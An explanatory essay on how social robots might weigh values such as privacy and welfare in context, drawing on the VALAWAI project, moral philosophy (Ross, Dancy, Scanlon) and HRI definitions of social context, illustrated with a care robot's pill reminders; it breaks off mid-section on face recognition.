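# How social robots make value-based choices in context, and what this requires of their design

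## What are social robots, and what does it mean for one to act on values?

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gesture or other social signals, for example as a companion, tutor or care assistant. Social robots work in private homes, care homes, hospital wards and classrooms, where the actions available to them often serve different human values. A value is something people consider worth protecting or pursuing, such as privacy, welfare or autonomy, and use to judge actions. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) want robots to consider these values when choosing how to act.

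Suppose a robot has spent a year in a family's house and has stored the fact that the father sees a therapist. While he is out, a visitor asks the robot how the father has been lately. The robot could repeat what it has on record, give a vaguer answer or decline to answer. If the visitor is the sister who found him the therapist, a refusal would be pointless and a little insulting. If his manager asks the same question, a full answer could keep him from being promoted.

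VALAWAI's *Social robots*, a plan from a European research project on value-aware AI, uses a case of this type as its main example and calls the value at stake discretion. The planned system must determine whether information is confidential and from whom, estimate the consequences of sharing it, and then disclose all, part or none of it. The plan assumes that the system already has information about everyone who lives in the home and how they are related. This assumption is optimistic, and it does not cover visitors, about whom the robot would usually have the least information.

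Products already on sale come close to this case. NEO, a humanoid home robot from the American company 1X, uses cameras to observe the house and remember things such as where the owner left the keys, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. 1X promises that NEO will be able to open the door to guests from the first day, according to The Robot Report.

### Social robots in 2026

Trade statistics count social robots as service robots, which the International Organization for Standardization defines as robots that perform useful tasks for humans or equipment. Using that definition, the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) puts shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. The definition includes warehouse carts because it does not require a robot to talk to anyone. Social robots are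 easier to describe by example. Lovot, a Japanese companion robot just under 50 centimetres tall, rolls up to people, hums, and recognises up to a hundred faces, but it cannot fetch a glass of water. Trend, an Austrian magazine, reports that a Danish consultancy has had 22 of them on trial in Danish and Swedish care facilities since August 2025. Staff there reportedly refuse to give them back, though the source for this claim runs the trial. According to the same article, a nursing home in Vienna used a Paro robot successfully but put it into storage when the project ended. Social robots can also be tutors. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) name schools, healthcare and private homes as places that robots are now entering, and they expect classroom robots to teach routines and ways of thinking as well as subjects.

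Home humanoids are the newest social robots. The Chinese firm PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots to buyers in seven cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and built its 10,000th in November, according to company statements and domestic press reports in Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. 1X (2026) announced full-scale production of NEO in April, with the first customer shipments planned for the same year. 1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today* lists the price as $20,000, or $499 a month. These machines still do little by themselves. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, says early NEO owners get only basic chores. For harder ones, they can let a remote 1X employee steer the robot and look through its cameras. Owners can mark a bathroom off limits for privacy, but then the robot won't clean it. Figure,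 a Californian rival, claims that its humanoids completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Those trials involved towels, beds and untidy living rooms, so the result doesn't show how a robot would handle the visitor's question.

### Three accounts of value

Robot researchers have mostly taken their idea of a value from outside robotics, and one source is the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. As Abbo and colleagues summarise his theory, values are deeply held beliefs, linked to emotion, that move people towards desirable goals such as independence or justice. They apply across situations, so someone who values honesty does so both at work and at home. People may be unaware of their values, whose influence is clearest when two of them conflict. Schwartz's revised list has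 19 values in four groups: openness to change (which includes self-direction), self-enhancement (power), conservation (tradition) and self-transcendence (universalism). He considers them universal because they serve needs that all humans share, namely those of the body, of coordinated social life, and of a group's survival and welfare.

Abbo and colleagues object that these assumptions do not fully apply to a robot, since it is not a biological organism. This objection seems weak, because the values at stake in the kitchen belong to the father, his sister and his manager, who all have bodies and live in groups, and Schwartz's list is about people like them. They argue more convincingly that a list psychologists drew up for life among humans may miss concerns that arise only once a robot is in the room, such as the unease of living constantly under a camera, or the humiliation an old man might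 feel when a machine rather than a nurse washes him.

In moral foundations theory, Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists propose that a handful of psychological systems underlie people's sense of right and wrong. They name each one by a pair of opposites: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, liberty and oppression. Loyalty and betrayal are relevant to the visitor's question, because telling the manager would feel like betrayal, but the theory does not help a designer work out why telling the sister would not. More generally, Abbo and colleagues call the foundations too abstract for direct use in design.

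They prefer an account by the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, usually known as the buck-passing theory. On this view, to call something good or valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to treat it in certain ways. The theory gets its name because it passes the role of providing reasons from value to those other properties. In the father's case, the reasons for silence are that he spoke in confidence, that he would be ashamed, and that the manager has power over him. His privacy adds no further reason of its own. Those facts are largely absent in the sister's case, so most of the reason for silence is absent too.

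Abbo and colleagues choose Scanlon's definition because, they argue, it imposes fewer constraints and so fits the fine detail of human-robot interaction better. They add that it follows no universal maxim and suits contractualist ethics, which they describe as stressing respect for individual preferences. The first reason is sound as far as it goes, because if a thing's value depends on its other properties, we have to look at a situation to know what is valuable in it. The second conflates two of Scanlon's ideas. His contractualism is a theory of right and wrong, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, while the buck-passing account is a theory of what value is. A person can accept either without the other. Scanlon also does not treat a person's reasons as a matter of what that person happens to want. The paper is inconsistent too, since it later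 uses Schwartz's definition to frame its own list of robot-related values. The choice of Scanlon is therefore best read as a statement of intent to let the particulars of a case decide what matters in it, rather than as a foundation for the rest of the work.

### Values, norms and preferences

People often don't distinguish between values, norms and preferences in ordinary talk, but a robot's designer has to. A norm is a shared expectation about what to do or not do in a given kind of situation, so it is more specific than a value. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes norms as patterns of behaviour that a group designs to satisfy its values. Its examples include the community rules of a social media site, the protocols that hospital physicians follow for end-of-life decisions, and the constraints that engineers build into a social robot.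 A preference is what a particular person likes or wants, which can be trivial and needs no justification.

Abbo and Belpaeme's *Values in Social Robots* gives an example that involves a norm, preferences and values. A host tells an arriving friend that he can take his shoes off if he wants. The remark reflects a house norm. The host's preference is for clean floors, and the friend's is to keep his shoes on. If the friend takes them off anyway, he gives up a little freedom out of respect for someone else's home, and freedom and respect are values. A robot programmed with only the norm would treat the host's suggestion as an order.

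The VALAWAI project has not settled on one definition of a value. In the part of their paper on VALAWAI, Della Santina and colleagues call values principles of behaviour, such as not harming others or speaking the truth. Abbo and Belpaeme, who work within the project, report that it defines a value as "a preference over states of the world". The difference would matter if a father wanted the robot to tell him what his teenage daughter says to it. If values are preferences, his wish and hers are the same kind of thing, and the robot has to balance them. If values are principles, her privacy may rule out his request however badly he wants an answer. The preference definition is attractive for engineering because a program can rank states of the world more easily than it can interpret a principle, and a preference can be about how other people fare as well as about oneself. But people also use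 values to criticise preferences, including their own, which is hard to express if a definition merges the two, so it is safer to keep "value" for the standard and "preference" for the want.

### Value awareness

VALAWAI, a project the European Union funds through its Horizon Europe research programme, aims to develop value-aware systems. Della Santina and colleagues say that value awareness goes beyond value alignment, which means behaving in accordance with human values. They compare a value-aware system to firefighters, who form a picture of the building, the people inside, the burning materials and the ways to put the fire out, use that picture to choose a course of action, and can afterwards explain their choice. Similarly, a value-aware system represents the values and norms that bear on the present situation, uses that representation to make or recommend a decision, and can justify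 the decision by it. The project is developing a toolbox of software components for such systems and is testing it in medical protocols, social media and social robots. The tools should also be able to warn users who break a norm and work out whether a given norm serves its intended value.

Two robots may both refuse to answer the manager, but for different reasons. One has a filter that blocks every question about health. The other refuses because it has a record that the fact is private to the father, that his sister already knows it, and that his manager could use it against him. They behave identically with the manager, so a test that used only that visitor could not distinguish them. Their behaviour differs when a paramedic asks what medication the father takes, or when the father comes home and asks why the robot kept quiet.

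His question is a weaker test than it looks, because a language model can easily produce a sentence about privacy after the event, whatever led to the choice. Abbo and Belpaeme plan to use such models in the supervising layer of their robot architecture, with the values written as text. They concede that the models often lack explainability because their reasoning is neither transparent nor verifiable, and they are considering a formal model of values as an alternative. A better test is to change the facts that bear on the value and check whether the robot's choice changes with them. By that standard, the first version of the discretion robot may be aware only in a limited sense, because VALAWAI takes the robot's frame of reference for confidentiality to be typical behaviour "as implemented by the rules in the system".

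None of this assumes that the robot cares about anything. The word "aware" can suggest that it does, and some researchers do use the word in that sense. Of the eight projects that Della Santina and colleagues survey, one uses awareness almost as a synonym for consciousness, while another opposes the two. Under VALAWAI's definition, a system needs only representations that it can use and report. VALAWAI's architecture draws on global neuronal workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious in the human brain, but only as a way of organising software components. Abbo and colleagues state that robots lack awareness, in the ordinary sense, and feel no discomfort when values conflict. "The robot respects his privacy" is therefore shorthand for saying that the software represents a value people hold and uses it to select an action. Users may well believe that the robot cares.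 When Trend's reporter told the Viennese philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh that Danish care staff say people definitely see Lovot as a person, he answered that its makers design it to give that impression. He also thinks that asking which values to build into a robot amounts to asking which values people want in elder care, in upbringing and in living together.

### The claim in two parts

Abbo and colleagues observe that a robot, like a person, can pursue conflicting values but generally cannot serve them all in a single action. They then make a two-part claim about context, meaning the facts about people, place, time and task that bear on what the robot should do. The two parts concern different agents at different times.

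According to the first part, a robot in use needs to understand the specific situations it meets in order to make value-based choices across varied settings. In one sentence, designers "must" give robots this understanding, and in the next, it "helps" robots with complex decisions. The weaker claim, that understanding helps, is hard to deny. Whether it is necessary depends on how much the situations vary. A robot that never discloses anything about anyone treats the manager correctly without any understanding, and it would need none in a house where only managers called. But it fails once the paramedic arrives. For the claim to be testable, "understanding" also needs a modest reading, in which the robot registers the facts that matter and its choice depends on them.

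The second part is about designers, who have to work out which values matter in a setting, often before any robot is there. Abbo and colleagues state as a belief, not a finding, that designers need contextual information to do this well. Their study, a literature review followed by expert discussions and a small trial of a design tool, did not compare designers who had such information with designers who lacked it.

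Designers could use context to choose a robot's values without the robot using context when it acts, or the reverse. A team might spend months on a hospital ward, learn that patients there fear gossip above all, and then build a robot with one fixed rule of silence. Another team might build a robot that tracks who is in the room, who is related to whom and what each person already knows, but take its values from a general list and never find out what the patients on that ward feared.

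## Why does a list of values not settle what a robot should do?

A team that takes its robot's values from a general list still has to decide how the robot should act on them. Suppose Anna, an old woman who lives alone, has a care robot that reminds her to take a pill at four o'clock. She, her family and the designers agree that the values that matter here are her welfare and her privacy. On Monday she is alone in the kitchen at four. On Tuesday a neighbour is having coffee with her, and a spoken reminder would reveal that Anna takes medication. The right action may differ between the two days even though the values are the same.

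Ranking the values doesn't help much. If welfare always comes first, the robot announces even a vitamin tablet to everyone in the room. If privacy always comes first, it says nothing about a heart drug that Anna needs within the hour. Each ranking gives a sensible result in some situations, but the robot can't tell from the ranking whether it is in one of them.

### How context enters the choice

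Context determines which values are at stake. When Anna is alone, no one else can hear a spoken reminder, so her privacy doesn't bear on the choice. Context also determines how far each action serves or harms a value. Speaking in front of the neighbour does real harm to Anna's privacy if the neighbour gossips and knows nothing about her health, but almost none if the neighbour collects her prescriptions. Context also affects which value comes first. After a bad fall, Anna may have told the robot she would rather be embarrassed than miss a dose.

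A simple score can represent all of this:

total(action, context) = sum over values of weight(value, context) × effect(action, value, context)

The weight is how much a value counts in the situation. The effect is how far the action serves the value (positive) or harms it (negative), here on a scale from −1 to 1. The robot calculates the total for each available action and chooses the action with the highest total. A value that is not at stake has an effect of zero for every action, so it does not influence the choice. In philosophy, this is a version of the additive model of reasons, which Keeling explains with a pair of scales. Reasons for an act go in one pan, reasons against it go in the other, and their combined weights settle whether one ought to do it.

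The numbers in this table are invented, and the brackets give the effects on welfare and privacy in that order.

| Situation | Weights (welfare, privacy) | Speak aloud | Wait | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna alone, pill not urgent | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.9, 0) = 0.45 | (0.3, 0) = 0.15 | Speak |
| Neighbour present, not urgent | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.9, −0.8) = 0.05 | (0.3, 0) = 0.15 | Wait |
| Neighbour present, urgent | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.9, −0.8) = 0.05 | (−0.6, 0) = −0.30 | Speak |
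| Neighbour present, not urgent, Anna has put health first | 0.7, 0.3 | (0.9, −0.8) = 0.39 | (0.3, 0) = 0.21 | Speak |

In the second row, for instance, speaking aloud scores 0.5 × 0.9 for welfare and 0.5 × −0.8 for privacy, for a total of 0.05. Waiting has a small positive effect on welfare because the robot can remind Anna after the neighbour leaves. If the pill is urgent, waiting harms her instead.

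Some of these choices depend much less on the exact numbers than others. When Anna is alone, speaking beats waiting at any positive weight on welfare. With the neighbour there and no urgency, the robot switches from waiting to speaking once the weight on welfare passes about 0.57, so a designer who chose 0.6 instead of 0.5 would have built a robot that speaks. At equal weights, it also speaks if the harm to privacy is milder than −0.6, and nobody can measure embarrassment that precisely.

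The robot may have a better option. Suppose it can send a message to Anna's wristband, with an effect of 0.7 on welfare (she might miss it) and −0.1 on privacy (the neighbour might see her glance at it). At equal weights the total is 0.30, which is higher than the totals for speaking and waiting in the second row. Part of the conflict arose because the robot had only a loudspeaker. A private output channel eases that conflict, which changing the weights could not do.

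One limit of the score as a theory is that only the product of weight and effect enters the total, so halving one and doubling the other changes nothing. If the robot speaks in front of the neighbour, an engineer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the software gave Anna's privacy too little weight or wrongly recorded that the neighbour already knew, and those two mistakes need different repairs. A more serious limit is that weights and effects may vary with context in any way, so some set of numbers will reproduce any choice. The formula records judgements about context, but somebody still has to make them. Engineers have several methods for filling in the numbers, but moral philosophers have long disputed whether general facts about values can fix them in advance.

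### Ross on duties that compete

The British philosopher Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, distinguished a prima facie duty from a duty proper. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if no other morally important feature were present. Ross lists keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning kindnesses, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone. If someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could instead prevent a serious accident, preventing the accident becomes the duty proper, though the promise still counts. By the same reasoning, when the robot speaks up about an urgent pill, Anna's privacy remains a reason for it to keep its voice down.

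Ross set this view against two simpler ones. He attributes to Kant the view that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, never give way to a duty to relieve distress. Ross thinks they sometimes do. The other view, which he takes from G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, is that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. In response, he imagines a case where keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for B, with everything else equal. Few people would think the extra unit justifies breaking the promise. A utilitarian can reply that broken promises weaken general trust, so everything else is never equal. Ross answers that we can always increase B's benefit until it just exceeds that loss too, and the promise still seems to bind. He adds the case of two men dying alone together, where breaking a promise could not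 affect anyone's trust afterwards.

The pill score has the defect Ross describes, because it counts only how well Anna fares on two measures. Suppose her daughter, when she set up the robot, promised Anna that it would never mention pills in front of visitors. A margin of 0.01 shouldn't be enough to justify breaking that promise. The designers can add promise-keeping to the score with its own weight, but the robot then needs a record of who promised what to whom, which it can't get from anything it sees in the kitchen. Ross argues more generally that other people are our creditors, spouses, children and friends as well as possible beneficiaries of what we do, and that each relationship creates its own duties.

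Ross gives a designer much less help with reaching the final verdict. The lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* (2015) reproduce a passage in which he says that right acts have the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, which sounds much like the score. But he sees no general rules for estimating how stringent the competing duties are. He says we have to study the situation until we form a "considered opinion (it is never more)", much as we judge a poem as a whole after noticing its good and bad qualities. He still thinks reflection is worthwhile, because people who reflect are more likely to act rightly than people who act on a whim. He also thinks the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

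If Ross is right, a designer can safely fix the list of considerations a robot looks for, but should treat any weights as estimates that will be wrong in some cases. His evidence is open to question because it consists of the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people". A design team that relied on its own convictions would build in the opinions of a rather small group.

### Can a reason change sides?

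For Ross, a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else counts for more. Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons have to be so constant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives his example about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. The same reason now supports the opposite conclusion, rather than being outweighed. Reasons for action can also reverse. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour when the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life. Dancy calls this the holism of reasons. He uses it to support particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on moral principles.

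The presence of Anna's neighbour can also count either for or against a spoken reminder. On Tuesday it counts against one. If Anna has asked her neighbour to check that the pills get taken, it counts in favour, because the neighbour will hear the reminder and can help. In that case, a robot that subtracts 0.8 whenever anyone else is in the room gets both the direction and the amount wrong.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate, and that some ultimate reasons look constant. For instance, the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being always seems to count against it. The neighbour's presence isn't an ultimate reason either. It matters because it might expose Anna or might get her help, and exposure she doesn't want may always count against an action even though company doesn't. This seems right about the example,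 and it helps a designer, who should put weights on the things that matter in themselves and treat facts such as who is in the room as evidence about them. The robot still has to work out what the neighbour's presence means on a given day.

Generalists, who think moral judgement needs principles, accept for the sake of argument that a reason for an act in one situation can be a reason against it in another, but they deny that particularism follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) recounts Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's argument that these changes may follow a pattern that someone could write down. For example, the fact that a remark is funny may be no reason to make it if it would also offend (a defeater), may be a reason only if the audience will appreciate it (an enabler), and may be a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre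 (an intensifier). McKeever and Ridge argue that people could not judge well in new circumstances unless a finite number of considerations served as reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affected them in regular ways. Critics answer that this assumes people are wiser than they are, and that their moral skill may fail in circumstances unlike any they have met.

A program is a finite set of instructions for turning facts into a verdict. According to the philosopher Selim Berker, particularists are committed to saying that no finite formula can take all the reasons in a situation and determine whether an act is right. If that is true, a program can match good judgement over some range of cases but never over all of them. If generalists such as McKeever and Ridge are right, a complete specification exists, although nobody has written it. For anyone building a robot now, the practical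 difference is small, because either way the team writes a partial list of reasons and exceptions and has to test the robot on situations it did not consider when writing the list.

Another argument in this debate directly affects how to write the list of values. Some particularists say that any feature can matter morally in the right circumstances, even the colour of someone's shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, object that this leaves no deep difference between shoelaces and pain. Dancy answers that some reasons are defaults, which "arrive switched on" and stay on unless something switches them off. Pain counts against an act without further explanation, whereas shoelace colour matters only if special circumstances explain why.

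McKeever and Ridge reply that the distinction between default and other reasons has no metaphysical depth. If pleasure is a reason to do something unless the pleasure is sadistic, one can call sadism a defeater or call its absence an enabler, and the two descriptions are equivalent. That is true for someone who knows all the facts, but a robot usually doesn't. With complete information, the rule "keep Anna's medication private unless you know that the listener may hear about it" leads to the same choices as the rule "mention it freely unless you know that the listener may not". But when a stranger comes to the door and the robot doesn't know whether they may hear about it, the first rule makes the robot keep quiet and the second lets it talk. McKeever and Ridge do accept a practical version of the distinction, which is the one that matters for a machine with gaps in its knowledge.

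Principles also help people predict what an agent will do. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Dancy's 2004 book, *Ethics without Principles*, compares two imagined people: Gerry, a generalist who is predictable because he accepts certain principles, and Patty, a particularist who is predictable because she reliably sees what matters. Dancy thinks we can rely on people like Patty, which may be fair for adults we have known for years. But Anna's family have no such experience of the robot on the day it arrives, so a few stated rules would at least let them know roughly what to expect.

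### The relevance problem

So far the argument has assumed that the agent notices the facts that matter. Building an agent that does so is difficult, and cognitive scientists call this difficulty the frame problem, or the relevance problem. A system with a large store of facts must find the few that bear on its next action without going through them all. Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell Us About Moral Normativity?*, describe the problem as a long-standing obstacle to the idea that thinking is computation, that is, manipulating mental representations by rules a programmer could write down.

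Anna's robot may have recorded that the window is open, that her daughter is on speakerphone, that the neighbour used to be her pharmacist, that Anna took a painkiller at noon and that her shoelaces are brown. Any of the first four could change what it should do. If the robot holds 1,000 facts and each matters separately, it must check 1,000 things. But if one fact can change how another bears on the decision, as Dancy holds, it must also consider 499,500 pairs, as well as larger combinations. A rule for picking out the relevant facts would shorten the search, but which facts are relevant also depends on the situation, so writing that rule raises the same problem.

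Horgan and Timmons take the frame problem to support the view that no set of exceptionless principles fully captures morality. That conclusion doesn't have to follow. If McKeever and Ridge are right that reasons and defeaters are finite in number, the robot need only look for those on the list. Even a short list would save less work than it appears to, though, because a single item such as "someone else can hear" covers an open window, a speakerphone, a baby monitor and a visitor who has gone to the bathroom. The argument also concerns systems that follow explicit rules. A neural network trained on many situations doesn't search a list of facts in that way, so it might avoid the search but still pick out the wrong facts, and only testing would reveal this.

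A designer can simplify the problem by limiting the situations the robot will face. A robot that gives reminders in one kitchen to one person with four regular visitors can manage with a short list of relevant facts. A general home companion that follows its owner to the shops needs more than that, including a safe default, such as saying less, for situations it doesn't recognise.

### Contextual integrity

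For privacy, one theory specifies fairly exactly which facts to look for. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that protecting privacy means gathering and passing on information in ways that suit the context and follow its norms, so secrecy is not the aim. In an example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a physician may share a patient's symptoms and family history with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticises the theory but calls it perhaps the dominant one among policy-oriented scholars of privacy in law and computer science. It also credits the theory with explaining how people can keep an interest in privacy after telling a trusted third party something, which is Anna's position once the robot has her prescription.

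The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and terms of transmission, such as "in confidence" or "with the patient's consent". In Anna's case the subject is Anna, the sender is the robot, and the information is that she takes a certain pill at four. On Monday she is the only recipient, and she receives it for her own care. On Tuesday the neighbour also receives it, which is a breach because no norm permits it. If the visitor were the district nurse, the flow would fit the norms of medical care. If Anna had asked the neighbour to help with her pills, the terms would be different and the flow would be acceptable.

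A robot can also use the same five items to find better actions, by changing one and keeping the rest. The wristband removes the neighbour from the list of recipients. Saying "It's four o'clock, Anna" changes the type of information, because Anna knows what it means but the neighbour learns only the time. A designer who starts from "welfare versus privacy" could easily miss that option.

Contextual integrity identifies an improper flow of information, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should speak. When the pill is urgent, the robot should probably speak even though the flow is improper. In terms of the score, the theory helps to estimate the effect on privacy but doesn't determine how much privacy should count against welfare.

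Contextual integrity's reliance on existing norms is also a problem. Professions such as law and medicine have rules of confidentiality (Nissenbaum, 2007), but no comparable tradition covers a talking robot in someone's home. Existing norms can also be bad. If staff in a care home have always called out residents' medicines along the corridor, the practice fits the local norm, but residents may still have good reason to object. Raw sensor data raise another difficulty. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses bare GPS coordinates, which appear to have no meaning and so escape the theory's norms. Similarly, a log of when Anna's kitchen cupboard opens contains nothing about medication, but anyone who knows where she keeps her pills can infer her habits from it.

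### When adding up goes wrong

The score assumes that the value of an action is the sum of separate contributions. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of wholes that differ from the sum of their parts: mediocre footballers who play well together can beat a team of brilliant individualists, and good ingredients can make a disgusting dish. Similarly, Anna doesn't mind reminders and enjoys company, but a reminder in front of others could make her feel like a scolded child.

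Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) contrasts Moore's view, that the parts keep their value but the value of the whole can differ from their sum, with his own, that the parts change value with the context. The score accommodates Dancy's view, since effects can vary with context, but Moore's would need an extra term for the combination. Wolfgang Schwarz defends adding, provided that one counts only the features that ultimately matter. On his approach, the designers left dignity off Anna's list, and adding gives the right answer once they include it. Including the missing value is often a good solution, but each such case makes the list longer, and the team usually learns what was missing only after the robot has embarrassed someone.

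Adding up values also encourages a mistake in measurement. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised the habit of comparing two cases that differ in one factor and concluding that the factor makes the same difference everywhere. Suppose a team measures how much people mind a neighbour hearing about a vitamin tablet, and then subtracts the same amount when the tablet treats HIV. The measurement is accurate for the vitamin tablet, but it doesn't show how much people mind a neighbour hearing about HIV treatment.

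Another objection is that no sum of small gains should outweigh certain harms. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* describes a stagehand who collapses just before the curtain rises. It seems wrong to carry on with the opera to spare the audience a short delay, however large the audience is. Robots that send data to their makers could face a version of this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that uploading video of Anna in her bathroom would slightly improve fall detection for 10,000 other owners. Each gains 0.001 in welfare, or 10 in all, while Anna's privacy suffers the maximum harm of −1. With equal weights of 0.5, uploading scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, compared with zero for not uploading. Raising the weight on privacy to 0.9 still gives uploading a score of 0.1, and with enough owners the score would favour uploading at any privacy weight below 1.

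The alternative is to treat some protections as limits. The robot first discards every action that breaks a limit, then scores the rest. This works well for the bathroom video if the limit forbids uploading it without Anna's consent, since she may be glad to help. But limits bring back the difficulty that Ross found in Kant. Dancy points out that absolute principles cannot conflict, because if two of them do, one has to be abandoned. Suppose the robot must never reveal medication to a visitor and must never let Anna come to serious harm by keeping silent. If the pill is urgent while the neighbour is there and the wristband is charging, the robot has no permitted action. Its designers have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

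Uncertainty makes strict limits even harder to apply. There is nearly always some chance that someone will overhear, so a ban on any risk of disclosure would stop the robot from speaking whenever a window was open. The designers have to choose how likely disclosure must be before the ban applies. If they choose 1% rather than 10%, Anna will have more privacy but miss more reminders.

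## What must a robot know about a situation?

A designer who forbids reminders with more than a 10% chance of being overheard assumes that the robot can estimate that chance. To do so, Anna's robot has to find out who is in the flat, where they are and whether the window is open. Researchers call such facts "context" but disagree about what the word covers, and robots built on different definitions will look for different facts.

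### Definitions of context

The computer scientist Anind Dey defined context as any information that can characterise the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (Thompson, Candon and Vázquez, 2025) gives the example of a mobile app that guides visitors around a building. The user's companions are part of the context because they may affect which sights the user goes to see, but the weather isn't, because it makes no difference to an indoor tour. The definition works well once a programmer knows what is relevant, but it doesn't help much in finding that out. A programmer could easily overlook the weather when designing a robot to talk to Anna about her pills, yet it matters if she opens the window on a hot afternoon and the robot's voice carries into the street.

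In 2011, Riek and Robinson defined social context, for machines that analyse human behaviour, as the environment a person is in and four factors that may influence what the person does there: the situational context, the person's current role, the cultural conventions of both the person and the place, and the social norms of the place. In 2015, Nigam and Riek applied this definition to robots. They treated the robot as the agent with a role and cultural norms, and defined its social context as the "disjoint union" of the separate sets of facts. In mathematics, a disjoint union labels each item with the set it came from. These labels are useful when norms clash. If a manufacturer has built in a loud, cheerful greeting and the robot arrives on a ward where everybody whispers, the labels show which norm belongs to the ward.

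Neither definition includes the relationship between two people as a separate element, although that was the main difference between the sister and the manager who asked about the father's health.

Most robotics papers that use the term "social context" don't define it. Thompson and colleagues searched 27,843 papers that four conferences and one journal published between 2012 and 2023. They found the term or a close variant in 320, and kept the 58 that used it in the title or at least three times in the text. Four of the 58 gave a definition, including Nigam and Riek's. Huang and Mutlu included the physical setting, how the interaction is organised, and the participants' status and roles. Zaech and colleagues meant the positions and velocities of other agents, and Luber and colleagues meant the angle at which two agents approach each other. A robot could measure the manager's angle of approach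 precisely and still have no reason to be discreet with him. The undefined uses varied just as much. The most common meaning was the physical and social setting together, but others included a task, a field such as healthcare, and the state of society. A claim that a robot is "context-aware" therefore means little unless its makers list the facts it registers.

### Agents, environments and associations

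Thompson and colleagues propose their own definition of social context. It covers the attributes of agents (such as people, robots and pets), of the environments the agents are in, and of the associations between any of these. An attribute counts only if it influences the interaction, which is a sequence of actions that involves at least one human and one robot and has a beginning and an end. They draw the context as a graph, with agents and environments as nodes and associations as the lines between them.

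In one example, a firefighter steers a robot through a burning building from a safe distance. The graph has two environments because noise around the firefighter can distract her and smoke around the robot can affect her commands. When the robot reaches a victim, the victim joins the graph. In another example, a robot guides a visitor through an office where other people are working. The workers take no part in the interaction, but the robot and the visitor may lower their voices if the workers are paying attention to it, so the workers' attention belongs to the context. The same applies to Anna's neighbour when the robot is about to speak to Anna.

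To list the attributes, Thompson and colleagues sorted those they found in 27 papers about real-world interactions.

| Belongs to | Kind | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Location | Area, building, room |
| Environment | Objects | Objects used in the task, furniture, obstructions |
| Environment | Constraints on behaviour | Safety constraints, social norms |
| Environment | Physical properties | Size and condition, layout, time of day, brightness, noise level |
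| Agent | Actions | Content, pitch, length and pauses of speech; gaze, facial expressions, gestures; goal, task, planned path, consistency, strategy for recovery |
| Agent | Population characteristics | Age, race, gender, mental and physical health, income, education, employment |
| Agent | Physical state | Position, body pose, orientation, velocity |
| Agent | Appearance | Design, colour, body form, display, interface |
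| Agent | Mental states | Workload, abilities, capabilities, autonomy; role, experience, compliance with norms, personality; goals, needs, preferences; self-esteem, stress, emotional state |
| Association | Relationships | Relative role, group membership, authority; relative location |
| Association | Medium | Being on the spot, remote control, telepresence |
| Association | Mental states about others | Expectations, beliefs, perceptions; desires, cooperation; trust, novelty, interest, attitudes |

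They describe this as an initial, incomplete checklist. It has no heading for people's shared history or for a person's culture, though it includes the norms of a place under constraints.

A more serious problem for value-based choice is that the definition includes only what actually influences an interaction. Suppose the robot's software ignores the fact that the father spoke in confidence, and the manager doesn't know he did. That fact then has no influence on the robot's conversation with the manager, so the definition excludes it from the social context, even though it is the best reason for the robot to keep quiet. A designer who cares about values has to read "influence" as "should influence", and no survey of existing robots can establish which facts should influence an interaction.

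### People and roles

A robot can sense some of these facts, infer others from what it senses, and learn the rest only if somebody tells it. It can usually sense that a person is present, but identifying that person is harder. *COOL* (2026) describes a system that learns who owns which household objects. The system reduces each face to a list of numbers and compares it with the stored lists. It accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 0.60 and exceeds that of the second-best match by at least 0.03. If a visitor scored 0.66 against Anna's neighbour and 0.64 against Anna's sister, the system would reject both because a lead of 0.02 is too small, so the robot would detect a person but not identify them.

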